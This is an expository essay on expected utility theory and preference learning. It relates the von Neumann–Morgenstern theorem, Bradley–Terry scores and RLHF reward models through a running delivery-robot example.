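# Learning from Pairwise Preferences and Expected Utility Theory

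## Preferences, utility and learning from comparisons

Expected utility theory is the part of decision theory that deals with choices whose results are uncertain. Its central result is that if a person's preferences meet a few consistency conditions, each possible outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the risky prospect with the higher probability-weighted average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved this in 1947, and economists have treated it as the standard account of rational choice under risk ever since.

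Preference learning is an area of statistics and machine learning that uses records of people's choices, usually between two options at a time, to give each option a score. The options people tended to choose get higher scores. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, a program learns from the comparisons to score answers, and further training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high scores.

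The two subjects meet at that last step, because the training maximises an average score. Expected utility theory gives the conditions under which maximising an average is right, but those conditions concern choices between risky prospects. The people who compare answers hardly ever face such choices, since they see both answers in full before picking one. It is far from obvious that the numbers fitted to their picks can serve as the theory's utilities.

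An example helps distinguish the two kinds of number. A delivery robot carries parcels across a warehouse yard, and a run can go only three ways: the robot arrives quickly (Fast), arrives late (Slow), or hits something and wrecks the parcel (Crash). Each of these is a trajectory, a complete sequence of states and actions. The owner prefers Fast to Slow and Slow to Crash, but she can only choose the robot's policy, a rule for acting in each state. Because the yard is full of people and forklifts, a policy produces each trajectory with some probability. Cutting through the loading bay, for example, might give Fast nine times in ten and Crash the tenth time. Decision theorists call a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery, so an owner who chooses a policy is choosing a lottery.

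### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about a preference relation over lotteries. The notation L ≽ M means that the person finds L at least as good as M, L ≻ M that she finds it strictly better, and L ∼ M that she finds the two equally good. The expression pL + (1 − p)N stands for a compound lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise; the plus sign has nothing to do with adding outcomes together. Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, state the axioms in essentially this form, for all lotteries L, M and N:

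- Completeness: L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. The person can compare any two lotteries, if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then for some probability p, pL + (1 − p)N ∼ M. Some mixture of the best and the worst of the three is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: for any p above 0, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

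Any ranking requires completeness and transitivity, even a ranking of certain outcomes. Continuity is a stronger assumption than it looks. An owner might refuse to accept any chance of Crash, even one in a billion, for a quicker delivery. No mixture of Fast and Crash is then exactly as good to her as Slow, so her preferences violate continuity.

Expected utility theory depends most heavily on the independence axiom. Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh defend it with the example of a coin toss. Suppose a person prefers L to M. Heads gives her N whatever she chose, and tails gives her L or M according to her choice. Her choice matters only if the coin lands tails, and in that case she wants L, so she ought to choose the mixture that contains L even before she sees the coin. The argument is persuasive, but most rival theories of choice under risk drop or weaken this axiom.

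The theorem then runs as follows. A preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if some function u gives each outcome x a number u(x) such that

L ≽ M if and only if Σ p_L(x) u(x) ≥ Σ p_M(x) u(x),

where p_L(x) is the probability of x under L, and likewise for M. Any such u is a vNM utility. The theorem also has a uniqueness clause, which matters a good deal for what follows. If u represents a person's preferences in this way, then so does v = a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and nothing else does. The zero and the unit are free, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but everything between them has its place. Ratios of differences, for instance how far Slow lies below Fast compared with how far Crash lies below Slow, come out the same on every admissible scale. An ordinal utility has no such ratios. It gives only the order of outcomes, and any increasing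 transformation of it serves equally well.

The proof constructs u explicitly, as the robot example shows. The best outcome gets the number 1 and the worst gets 0, so u(Fast) = 1 and u(Crash) = 0. The owner then chooses between Slow for certain and a lottery that yields Fast with probability p and Crash otherwise. She takes the lottery at p = 1 and Slow at p = 0, so by continuity there is a probability in between at which she is indifferent. If she reports 0.9, then u(Slow) = 0.9.

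Indifference points like this one reduce any lottery to a chance of the best outcome against the worst, and the owner prefers the lottery with the larger chance of the best. Suppose a policy yields Fast with probability 0.7, Slow with 0.2 and Crash with 0.1. The owner finds Slow exactly as good as a 90% chance of Fast and a 10% chance of Crash, so by independence she can replace Slow with that lottery without changing how good the policy is. The 0.2 chance of Slow becomes 0.18 of Fast and 0.02 of Crash, which gives a 0.88 chance of Fast and a 0.12 chance of Crash in total. The 0.88 is the policy's average utility, 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0. She would rather have Slow for certain, because its utility is 0.9. The same construction shows that the utilities are unique once somebody has picked numbers for Fast and Crash, because the indifference point then determines the number for Slow.

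The 0.9 describes the odds at which the owner would trade one outcome for another, not how pleased she is when the parcel arrives late. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this when they wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing for which taking averages is legitimate. Finding the 0.9 also requires asking the owner about lotteries, because her ranking of the outcomes doesn't determine it. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out, knowing only that a person prefers x to y and y to z doesn't tell us whether she would take y or an even chance of x and z.

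### Scores from repeated choices

Psychologists and statisticians found another way to derive numbers from choices, which relies on people's inconsistency and needs no lotteries. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone observed that one person comparing the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions gives different verdicts, and he used the proportion of verdicts each way to place the specimens on a scale. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed what is now called the Bradley-Terry model, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already worked out for chess in the 1920s. Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available.

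Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect these derivations and many others. In its original form the Bradley–Terry model gives every option a positive strength π, and the probability that a person chooses A over B is π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). Taking logarithms, with s = log π, turns this into the form that machine learning uses:

P(A over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

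The number s(A) is the score of A. Put another way, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their scores. Equal scores mean an even chance; a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. The S-shaped curve σ, known as the logistic curve, is the link function: it converts a difference of scores into a probability of choice. Thurstone's model has the cumulative normal curve in its place, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very similar fits. (Why either curve should describe a person's judgements depends on what one assumes about the noise in them.)

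The formula is a testable hypothesis about choices, and a bolder one than it seems. Suppose the owner is asked repeatedly over several weeks, and picks Fast over Slow at odds of 3 to 1 and Slow over Crash at odds of 19 to 1. Under the model these odds multiply, so she must pick Fast over Crash at odds of 57 to 1. With a hundred options, the model has to account for 4,950 pairs using only 99 free differences of score.

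Fitting it means finding the scores under which the recorded choices were most probable. If each comparison has a winner w and a loser l, the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood

ℓ(s) = Σ log σ(s(w) − s(l)),

with one term for each comparison. Say the owner has made 100 comparisons of Fast with Slow and chosen Fast 75 times. Write d for the difference in score. The sum is then 75 log σ(d) + 25 log(1 − σ(d)), which is largest where σ(d) = 0.75, so d = log 3, or about 1.10. If she also chose Slow over Crash in 95 comparisons out of 100, that difference is log 19, about 2.94. With Crash at 0, Slow gets 2.94 and Fast 4.04. Only differences enter the likelihood, so the zero is arbitrary here too. The unit is not, because the link function fixes it.

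If the owner picks Fast over Slow 100 times out of 100, a larger d always makes her choices more probable, so no finite d is best. Hamilton and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that, however one splits the options into two groups, people have at least once preferred some member of the second group to some member of the first. An owner with a firm ranking of Fast, Slow and Crash breaks that assumption. Oddly, the more reliably a person chooses, the less her choices reveal about distances. Developers handle this by stopping the fit early or penalising large scores, so the distances partly reflect those decisions.

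### From scores to a trained policy

Nobody can collect repeated comparisons of every answer a language model might give. So developers train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and puts out a score r(x, y). A labeller, the person (or sometimes another model) who judges which of two options is better, marks one answer as the winner. Training adjusts the network to minimise

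−Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the winning answer and y_l the losing one. This is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with its sign reversed. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, by an amount proportional to the probability that the network had given to the wrong result, so a choice that the network already predicts with confidence changes almost nothing. The network's advantage over a table of scores is that it can also score answers nobody has compared.

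Labellers often record how much better one answer is, as well as which one they prefer. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert mentions that Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale running from one answer being far better to the other being far better. He adds that in practice almost everyone reduces such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. This discards the labeller's judgement of how much better the answer was, so the distances between scores have to come from the pattern of wins and losses.

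The last stage trains the policy, which for a language model is the model itself, since it settles the probability of each answer to a prompt. The usual objective is to find the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β is the price of moving. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is least trustworthy on answers unlike any that labellers compared, and a policy under heavy optimisation tends to find such answers. For a policy free to set the probability of every answer, the best solution has a simple form: multiply the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. If β is 1 and labellers chose one answer over another by three to one, the trained policy's odds between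 the two are three times what they were at the start. The sizes of the scores carry straight through into behaviour, in other words, and not only their order.

The same method works for robots. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) remark in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* that reinforcement learning from preferences uses much the same models as the rest of preference learning, with trajectories as the objects people compare. Reinforcement learning usually also treats the value of a trajectory as the sum of the rewards for each step, called the return, which requires assumptions beyond the four axioms.

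### Does the theorem license the reward model?

Reward modelling assumes that one number per option is enough, and people often cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to justify this. Lambert describes it as the result that RLHF "leans on" to justify a scalar reward. In the matching chapter of his book, *The Nature of Preferences*, he writes that in theory it gives the designer "license" to build such functions. The argument is that if people's preferences obey the theorem's axioms, then one utility function represents them, and choosing rationally means maximising its average. A developer who fits a score to people's preferences and maximises the average would therefore seem to be choosing rationally on their behalf.

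Lambert himself rejects this justification, arguing in the lecture that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold for human feedback. Preferences change during and after labelling, depend on context and on how the question is framed, and can become intransitive when the options are complex. They also have many dimensions, which the reward model reduces to one. He also complains that the field treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable, although they come from different disciplines and behave differently. A cost in control engineering is physical and measurable, while a preference is unstable and may not be a single quantity.

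These complaints are not equally serious for the theorem. Intransitive choices violate an axiom directly. A person whose preferences drift may have one preference relation in the morning and another in the evening, each of which may satisfy the axioms. The problem arises when a developer pools the two, because the axioms describe a single relation. Having many dimensions violates no axiom in itself, since a person can care about speed, safety and politeness and trade them off against one another. Representing her preferences with a single number becomes impossible only if she cannot compare some of the combinations, which violates completeness, or puts one concern absolutely before the rest, which violates continuity.

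The licence argument has a gap even if the owner's preferences satisfy every axiom, because the theorem guarantees that a vNM utility exists but not that the fitted score is that utility. The robot owner's indifference point put Slow at 0.9 of the way from Crash to Fast, whereas her choice frequencies put it at 2.94/4.04, or about 0.73. She has broken no axiom, and the Bradley–Terry model may describe her choices perfectly. The figures differ because the first measures how much risk she would accept and the second how often she wavers. Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh attach the same condition to the theorem, that one must first make sure the utility being maximised is a vNM utility.

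Benavoli and Azzimonti base utility-based preference learning on another theorem, which Gérard Debreu published in 1954. Under suitable consistency conditions, a ranking of options has a utility function that reproduces it. This theorem fits comparison data much better because it does not involve lotteries. But the utility is only ordinal, so its average depends on which of the equally good utility functions one chooses.

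Lambert observes that people in practice judge RLHF by how well the resulting models perform. A practitioner could therefore argue that a method that makes models more useful needs no theoretical justification. That seems a fair defence where somebody can measure the results directly. It is weaker for rare, severe outcomes like Crash, which may hardly appear in any test, and where the whole decision depends on how much the score penalises them.

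For anyone who has a learned score and wants to maximise its average, then, there are several things to establish, and it saves effort to take them in this order:

1. What the score is for. Some decisions need only the order of the options, and then much of the difficulty goes away.
2. If the decision needs distances as well, whether choice frequencies can supply them, and on what assumptions about noise.
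3. Whether the person's preferences over whole trajectories allow a separate reward for each step, and what labellers are judging when they see only a segment, a part of a trajectory.
4. Whether the labellers' choices are free of cycles, of pairs they cannot compare, and of shifts with context.
5. Whether their choices between lotteries respect independence, which nobody can find out without offering them some.
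6. Whose preferences the score represents once the comparisons come from many people who disagree.
7. What else to maximise, if the score has failed one of these checks.

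## Which decisions need more than a ranking

A developer who has learned a score from comparisons can use it in at least three ways. She can have a language model write several answers and show the user the one with the highest score. She can train a policy to maximise the average score. Or she can maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as RLHF normally does. These uses require different amounts of information from the score. A good way to find out how much each requires is to check how far one could distort the score before the decision changed.

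### Three uses and the distortions they tolerate

To choose the best of several certain outcomes, we only need to know their order. If answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 2, A is the better choice, and cubing both scores doesn't change that. Any increasing transformation of the scores preserves their order, so an ordinal utility is enough, and ordinary comparisons are the right data for learning one.

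Maximising average utility requires more than a correct ranking of outcomes. By the uniqueness clause of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, changing the utilities preserves the order of all lotteries only if the change is positive affine, from u to a·u + b with a above 0. Suppose the robot's owner is a little more cautious than the earlier one, and finds Slow exactly as good as a 95% chance of Fast and a 5% chance of Crash. With Fast at 1 and Crash at 0, her vNM utility for Slow is 0.95. The shortcut through the loading bay gives a 90% chance of Fast and a 10% chance of Crash, so its average utility is 0.9, and she would rather the robot took the slow route. Now suppose a program has learned her ranking perfectly but has put Slow at 0.5. It will correctly predict all her choices between two certain outcomes, but it will send the robot through the loading bay, because 0.9 is more than 0.5.

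She doesn't need the exact figure of 0.95, because any value above 0.9 gives the right choice between these two routes. She would need a finer measurement only for a shortcut with a crash rate close to 5%. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes a similar point about random rewards. Most applications need only the mean of each reward's distribution, because much of reinforcement learning maximises expected return.

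With a penalty, the starting model enters the calculation too. Since the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β), any two answers A and B end up with

new odds of A to B = old odds × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

Adding a constant to both scores leaves the policy unchanged because the constant cancels out, even if it differs from prompt to prompt. For a fixed β, this is the only change to the scores that keeps the policy the same. If the original scores tripled the odds, for example, doubling the scores multiplies the odds by nine, unless the developer also doubles β.

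The table shows all three uses for the cautious owner's utilities and for three altered versions of them. In the last column, Fast and Slow are answers whose probabilities a policy can set directly, starting from even odds, with β = 1.

| Scores of Fast, Slow, Crash | Change | Best certain outcome | Slow route or shortcut? | Odds of Fast to Slow after penalised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.95, 0 | none | Fast | Slow route (0.95 against 0.9) | 1.05 |
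| 11, 10.95, 10 | add 10 | Fast | Slow route (10.95 against 10.9) | 1.05 |
| 20, 19, 0 | multiply by 20 | Fast | Slow route (19 against 18) | 2.72 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | same order, new distances | Fast | Shortcut (0.9 against 0.5) | 1.65 |

The same contrast appears in tasks with many steps. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves theorems about which rewards lead to the same behaviour. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal. But some policies maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, which is close to what the divergence penalty does. Two rewards produce the same policy of this kind only if they differ by certain ways of moving reward between steps or between possible next states, none of which rescales the reward.

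Somebody therefore has to choose the unit. One common way is to standardise the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) proves that any two rewards that differ by a positive affine transformation become identical once standardised. But β then has meaning only relative to how much the scores vary over the answers used to standardise them, which has little to do with anybody's preferences. A developer can avoid this problem by limiting the divergence and maximising the average score within that limit, because doubling every score then doesn't change the result.

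The form of the penalty also matters, because changing it can have the same effect as transforming the reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric, and a developer could measure it from the starting model to the trained one instead of the usual way round. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that this gives the same policy as the usual penalty would if she first replaced each reward R by −β log(Z* − R) plus a constant, where Z* is a number larger than any reward available for that prompt. This replacement is increasing and strictly convex, so it keeps the rewards in the same order but widens the gaps between high rewards relative to those between low ones.

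A developer sometimes has good reason to transform the reward before training. *InfAlign* (2024) considers models whose output goes through a further procedure when people use them, such as drawing several answers and keeping the best. It shows that the right transformation depends on that procedure and on the starting model. A reward can also rank answers correctly and still train a model badly. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), if the starting model's answers get very similar scores, the gradient that drives training almost vanishes and the model changes little for a long time. Both results are about optimisation, so a transformation that improves training does not necessarily give a better account of which risks the owner would accept.

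### The standard gamble

The cautious owner's 0.95 came from the same kind of questioning as the earlier owner's 0.9, which decision analysts call the standard gamble. In practice the questioner raises p, the lottery's chance of Fast, whenever the owner takes Slow for certain, and lowers it whenever she takes the lottery. Halving the remaining interval each time gets close to her indifference point within six or seven questions. Every further outcome needs its own series of questions against the same two end points. The procedure also allows a check, because the numbers imply answers to questions nobody has asked yet. If Slow is worth 0.95, an even chance of Slow or Crash should be exactly as good to her as a 47.5% chance of Fast with Crash otherwise. An owner who clearly prefers one of them has either made a mistake along the way or does not satisfy the independence axiom. (People also tend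 to treat probabilities near 0 and 1 as if they were something else, which distorts the recorded p.)

A reward model may predict new comparisons very well while the distances between its scores are badly wrong, so collecting more ordinary comparisons does not ensure that the distances are right. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. The paper covers how many comparisons a program needs for two separate goals, predicting the person's choice from an unseen pair and recovering the weights. If the person's answers contain no noise, a reasonable number of passively collected pairs is enough for prediction, but for a large set of data distributions no program can recover the weights efficiently from such pairs without strong modelling assumptions.

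If one delivery in every recorded pair is both quicker and safer than the other, any positive weights on speed and safety predict all of the owner's choices. A researcher who can choose the pairs will set speed against safety to narrow down the rate at which the owner trades them, much as the standard gamble narrows down p. Ge and colleagues prove that the weights can then be learned efficiently. However, even perfect weights only settle choices between outcomes that are certain, because cubing the weighted sum leaves those choices unchanged but changes the averages used to compare gambles.

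### Trade-offs between prompts

Even without risk, a decision can depend on how much better one option is than another. Suppose a developer must choose between two language models and knows exactly how each will answer every prompt. On one prompt, Model A avoids a dangerous medical error that Model B makes. Model B has better spelling and style on two others. Counting wins favours B by two to one, but most people would want A because avoiding the medical error matters more than better spelling and style.

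Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use roughly this example, with the medical correction worth 100 and the stylistic ones 0.2 each. A ranking for each prompt is enough if one available model gives the best answer to every prompt, since the rankings would identify that model. But training can improve a model on some prompts and harm it on others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. This suggests that the problem occurs in practice, although it was a single run and a higher loss does not necessarily mean a worse answer.

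Their formal treatment describes a language model as a rule that assigns each prompt x a lottery over answers. If the developer's preferences over whole models satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, then there is a function r(x, y) such that she prefers whichever model π has the larger total

Σ_x Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y).

A second function represents the same preferences exactly when it equals a·r(x, y) + b(x), with the same positive a for all prompts. The shift b(x) can vary between prompts because the policy does not affect which prompts arrive. Multiplying only the medical prompt's scores by a thousandth, however, would preserve the order of answers to each prompt but give Model B the larger total. Developers make this kind of change when they standardise scores separately within each prompt.

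Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm told only which of two answers to the same prompt is better can return the developer's favourite model for every preference she might have and every set of feasible models. This holds however many comparisons the algorithm is given. The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model 1 is better on the first prompt and Model 2 is better on the second. Two developers could agree completely about the answers to each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so that one prefers Model 1 and the other prefers Model 2. Both would label every comparison identically, so the algorithm would return the same model to both, which would be the wrong model for one of them.

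The argument is sound, but its scope depends on its assumptions. It assumes that the labels contain no noise, so a program cannot use choice frequencies to estimate distances. It also assumes a single developer's preferences, so the problem does not come from combining the preferences of people who disagree. The theorem rules out only an algorithm that always succeeds, and one that usually succeeds might be good enough.

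Whitfill and Slocum conclude that developers need "cardinal" feedback, meaning numbers with meaningful distances. The proof suggests a slightly different problem, which is that the usual data lack comparisons across prompts. Asking for numbers is one way to get them, but a plain choice between options that cover both prompts would also work. The two developers agree about each prompt even when the options are lotteries over answers to it, so standard gambles within a prompt would not distinguish them. Asking "would you rather have the medical error corrected or the spelling improved?" would, and labellers already answer binary questions like this.

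Any method has to account for how often users send each prompt. The total above has no separate term for this frequency, so r must include it. A labeller who judges one answer cannot know how many users will send that prompt, so the training set would have to contain prompts in the same proportions as users send them, or the developer would have to reweight it.

### Strength of preference and attitude to risk

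In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) describe what a ranking lacks as strength of preference, meaning how much better Fast is than Slow, or a correct diagnosis than a wrong one. Their opening example is an AI system that must choose between a risky action, usually good but occasionally catastrophic, and a safe one that is always mediocre. They suggest that the safe action may be best if people only slightly prefer the good outcome to the mediocre one, while a strong preference could justify the risk. Economists disputed for decades whether the strength of a preference between guaranteed outcomes settles such choices.

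Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, use oranges to distinguish how much a person values outcomes from how they respond to risk. Someone is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight or none. The lottery gives four on average, so she is risk averse by the usual definition. But if going from no oranges to three means as much to her as going from three to eight, her indifference follows from how she values oranges, and risk has no effect on it. Dyer and Sarin call her relatively risk neutral.

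To make this exact they use a measurable value function v, which orders differences between certain outcomes:

her preference for w over x is stronger than her preference for y over z if and only if v(w) − v(x) > v(y) − v(z).

Like vNM utility u, v is unique up to a positive affine change, so differences in either can be meaningfully compared. Both put outcomes in the same order, so u is an increasing function of v, but its graph need not be a straight line. If the graph bends downwards, the person is relatively risk averse, meaning more cautious than her strengths of preference explain. When outcomes are amounts of something, she is relatively risk averse wherever −u″/u′, the standard measure of risk aversion, is larger than −v″/v′. Someone can be risk neutral in the usual sense and still be relatively risk prone. This is true of a person who judges gambles by the average number of oranges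 if each extra orange means less to her than the last.

Suppose the robot's owner says that getting Slow instead of Crash matters four times as much to her as getting Fast instead of Slow. That puts v(Slow) at 0.8, while her standard gamble put u(Slow) at 0.95. A developer who treated 0.8 as a vNM utility would choose the shortcut, which averages 0.9, and she would object.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did a little to encourage the confusion between utility and strength of preference. Wakker (1994) recounts in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion* that they wrote in several places that their utilities allowed one to order differences, then explained in a footnote that this language only helped the verbal discussion and had no place in the axioms. Kenneth Arrow insisted in 1951 that such utilities did not measure any intrinsic amount of good in an outcome. Daniel Ellsberg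 explained in 1954 that the word "utility" had acquired a peculiar sense, and in 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa listed reading these utilities as strengths of preference among several fallacies. The reason is that the axioms mention only choices between lotteries. The theorem shows that the utilities predict those choices, and any further meaning given to them is speculation.

John Harsanyi, by contrast, held that a person's preferences between lotteries should depend only on how strongly she prefers one outcome to another. If she prefers some middling outcome to Crash as strongly as she prefers Fast to the middling outcome, then the middling outcome should be as good as an even chance of Crash or Fast. Ellsberg and Peter Fishburn rejected this because the axioms for strength of preference don't involve risk. In *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* (1982), Sarin identified what is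 required for strength of preference to match preferences between lotteries in this way. The key condition is that how strongly a person prefers one result to another in one state of the world must not depend on what she would have got in the others. For example, how strongly the owner prefers Slow to Crash when a forklift appears cannot depend on how the run would have gone without the forklift. Many people would accept this condition, but it does not follow from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

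Experiments do not settle the matter. The two functions coincided in only three of the 29 cases in which researchers measured both, but relative risk aversion, the difference one might have expected, appeared in just ten. Wakker argues that fluctuating preferences, differences between methods of asking, measurement error and distorted probabilities can explain such gaps without two separate functions. He also doubts that anyone can observe v. He would like a single concept of utility that has meaning before risk is considered, just as physicists have a single concept of mass that they can measure in many ways. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) find a similar, earlier position in Patrick Suppes, who held that utility represents differences in preference but is still connected to choices.

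Wakker's view is of limited help to someone with a learned score, because he accounts for the rest of a person's attitude to risk by transforming the probabilities, so she does not maximise the plain average of his single utility. It is safer to treat strength of preference and vNM utility as different until somebody has checked. Judgements of strength are still useful, because a few gambles can be enough to convert them into vNM utilities. David Bell and Raiffa argued that a rational person's relative risk aversion should be constant, in which case a relatively risk-averse person's u equals −exp(−k·v), up to a positive affine change, and one gamble is enough to find k. For the owner, with 0.8 on the scale of strength and 0.95 on the scale of utility, k is about 2.75, and an outcome halfway up the scale of strength would have a utility of about 0.80. Dyer and Sarin show that some quite ordinary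 pairs of u and v violate this constancy, so it would be wise to try a second gamble.

### Willingness to pay as a measure

Whitfill and Slocum measured the strength of preferences in money. They hired five labellers, who compared pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and stated the most they would be happy to pay to get the better answer. In a variant, labellers set the value of a reference improvement at 1 and expressed the others relative to it. This produced about 25,000 judgements. The labellers reported that stating an amount made each comparison only 6–10% longer. Agreement between labellers on a small common set was about 67%. In one of the paper's two printed examples, a labeller put a high price on getting a full answer instead of one that reads only "#NAME?", which looks like a spreadsheet error rather than a language model's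 output.

Training then fits r by minimising the squared error between r(x, y′) − r(x, y) and w, the amount the labeller would pay to go from y to y′. A second theorem guarantees that, with enough data, maximising the average of this r gives the developer's favourite model. The theorem assumes that the developer's utility is quasi-linear in money, which means that a given sum adds the same amount to her utility whatever answer she gets, and that five dollars adds five times as much as one.

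Dyer and Sarin found that willingness to pay is a sound measure of strength of preference only if the value of the outcome and the value of the money add together. Even then, it gives only the order of the differences in value. To conclude that one improvement is worth five times another, we must also assume that each dollar is worth as much as the last. That is a fair approximation for small sums, but it fails for an answer that might save somebody's life, where the amount a labeller would pay depends on how much money they have.

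A further problem arises if the score is to guide choices under risk. Suppose the robot's owner would pay $5 to have Fast rather than Slow and $20 to have Slow rather than Crash. These amounts put Slow at 20/25, or 0.8, as her judgement of strength did. If her vNM utility were quasi-linear, her standard gamble would also give 0.8, and she would be neutral about risks to money, so $10 for certain would be exactly as good to her as an even chance of $20 or nothing. Her standard gamble gave 0.95, so she does not fit the assumption. The labellers' payments were also imaginary. Whitfill and Slocum reply that economists often find stated and real payments similar, and that a uniform exaggeration would do no harm because it only changes the unit. An exaggeration that grew with the importance of the topic would change the relative distances.

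To test whether the amounts carry information that ordinary comparisons lack, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the amounts and another on the bare choices, then measured how well each predicted the amounts in held-out data. The first model's squared error was 55.92% lower. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only the first model was trained to reduce that error. A difference in scale could also account for much of the gap. For example, if the predictions and the data are both centred on zero and have the same spread, but a correlation of only 0.2, shrinking the predictions by the right factor cuts the squared error by 40% without adding any information about which improvements matter most. A correlation would be a better test because it ignores such rescaling. Kaufmann and colleagues propose one for this purpose, between the sizes of the true and predicted differences in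 utility, although it requires true utilities or some approximation to them.

Whitfill and Slocum also offer a second piece of evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. They say it implies that stated values should follow a logistic distribution, whereas the actual values are more peaked and have thinner tails. But the model's logistic curve describes how one person's choices vary when she compares the same pair repeatedly. It doesn't restrict how score differences vary across pairs, which depends on which pairs the data set includes. If every pair differed in score by exactly 1, the histogram would be a single spike, and the model could still be true. One could defend the inference by assuming that each stated value contains the same momentary noise as a choice, but this is an additional assumption, and the histogram would test it together with the model.

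A smaller experiment supports the money labels much more strongly. Whitfill and Slocum took pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which whole model she preferred. They then checked which model each training method would favour, given her judgements about the separate prompts. Over 401 trials, the method that used amounts favoured a model she liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83.3%. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the method that used amounts was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. Bare choices were therefore enough in most trials, and when the prompts conflicted, the amounts usually resolved the conflict as the labeller would. These trade-offs involved no uncertainty about which answers a model would give, so no labeller had to weigh a likely improvement against a small chance of disaster.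 Whitfill and Slocum list ratings derived from lottery choices among the methods still to try.

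## Reading a utility scale from choice frequencies

Ordinary comparison data may contain information about distances on a utility scale, because people do not always give the same answer twice. If the robot's owner picks Slow over Crash almost every time but Fast over Slow only about three times in four, this suggests that Slow is further from Crash than from Fast. Anyone who fits the Bradley–Terry model and averages the resulting scores relies on this inference. Whether the inferred distances match the owner's vNM utility depends on why her answers vary.

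### Frequencies as measures of difference

Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, worked out when choice frequencies put differences in order on some scale s, so that

P(A over B) ≥ P(C over D) if and only if s(A) − s(B) ≥ s(C) − s(D).

His main condition is that if a person picks A over B at least as often as C over D, she also picks A over C at least as often as B over D. This condition is necessary because both statements are equivalent to s(A) + s(D) ≥ s(B) + s(C) on any such scale. He also assumes that the options are rich enough to leave no gaps in the frequencies they can produce. The scale is then unique up to a positive affine transformation, as a vNM utility is, and the result does not require assuming a link function.

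If deliveries could take any length of time, the owner could look for a delivery time that loses to Fast exactly as often as it beats Slow. Its utility would be halfway between theirs. The owner could then find the quarter points in the same way, and so on. But there may be no such series of intermediate outcomes between Slow and Crash, and with only a few options the analyst has to assume a link function instead.

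The scale s need not be a vNM utility, even though it is unique up to the same changes. If the options are all certain outcomes, Debreu's conditions don't restrict the owner's choices between gambles, so s could be the measurable value function that Dyer and Sarin distinguish from vNM utility, or something else.

### Deriving the Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to obtain a link function is to assume that an option's appeal fluctuates. Each time the owner considers A, its momentary appeal is s(A) + ε_A, where ε_A is a random error, and she picks whichever option appeals more at that moment. Economists call this an additive random utility model. To get the Bradley–Terry model, assume that the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which

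P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/τ)).

The number τ sets how widely the errors spread. Write d for s(A) − s(B). The owner picks A if ε_B is at most ε_A + d, and if ε_A happens to equal x, the probability of that is exp(−exp(−(x + d)/τ)). What remains is to average over x, which Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, do by substituting t = exp(−x/τ). The new variable has density exp(−t), so

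P(A over B) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t) · exp(−t·exp(−d/τ)) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/τ)) = σ(d/τ).

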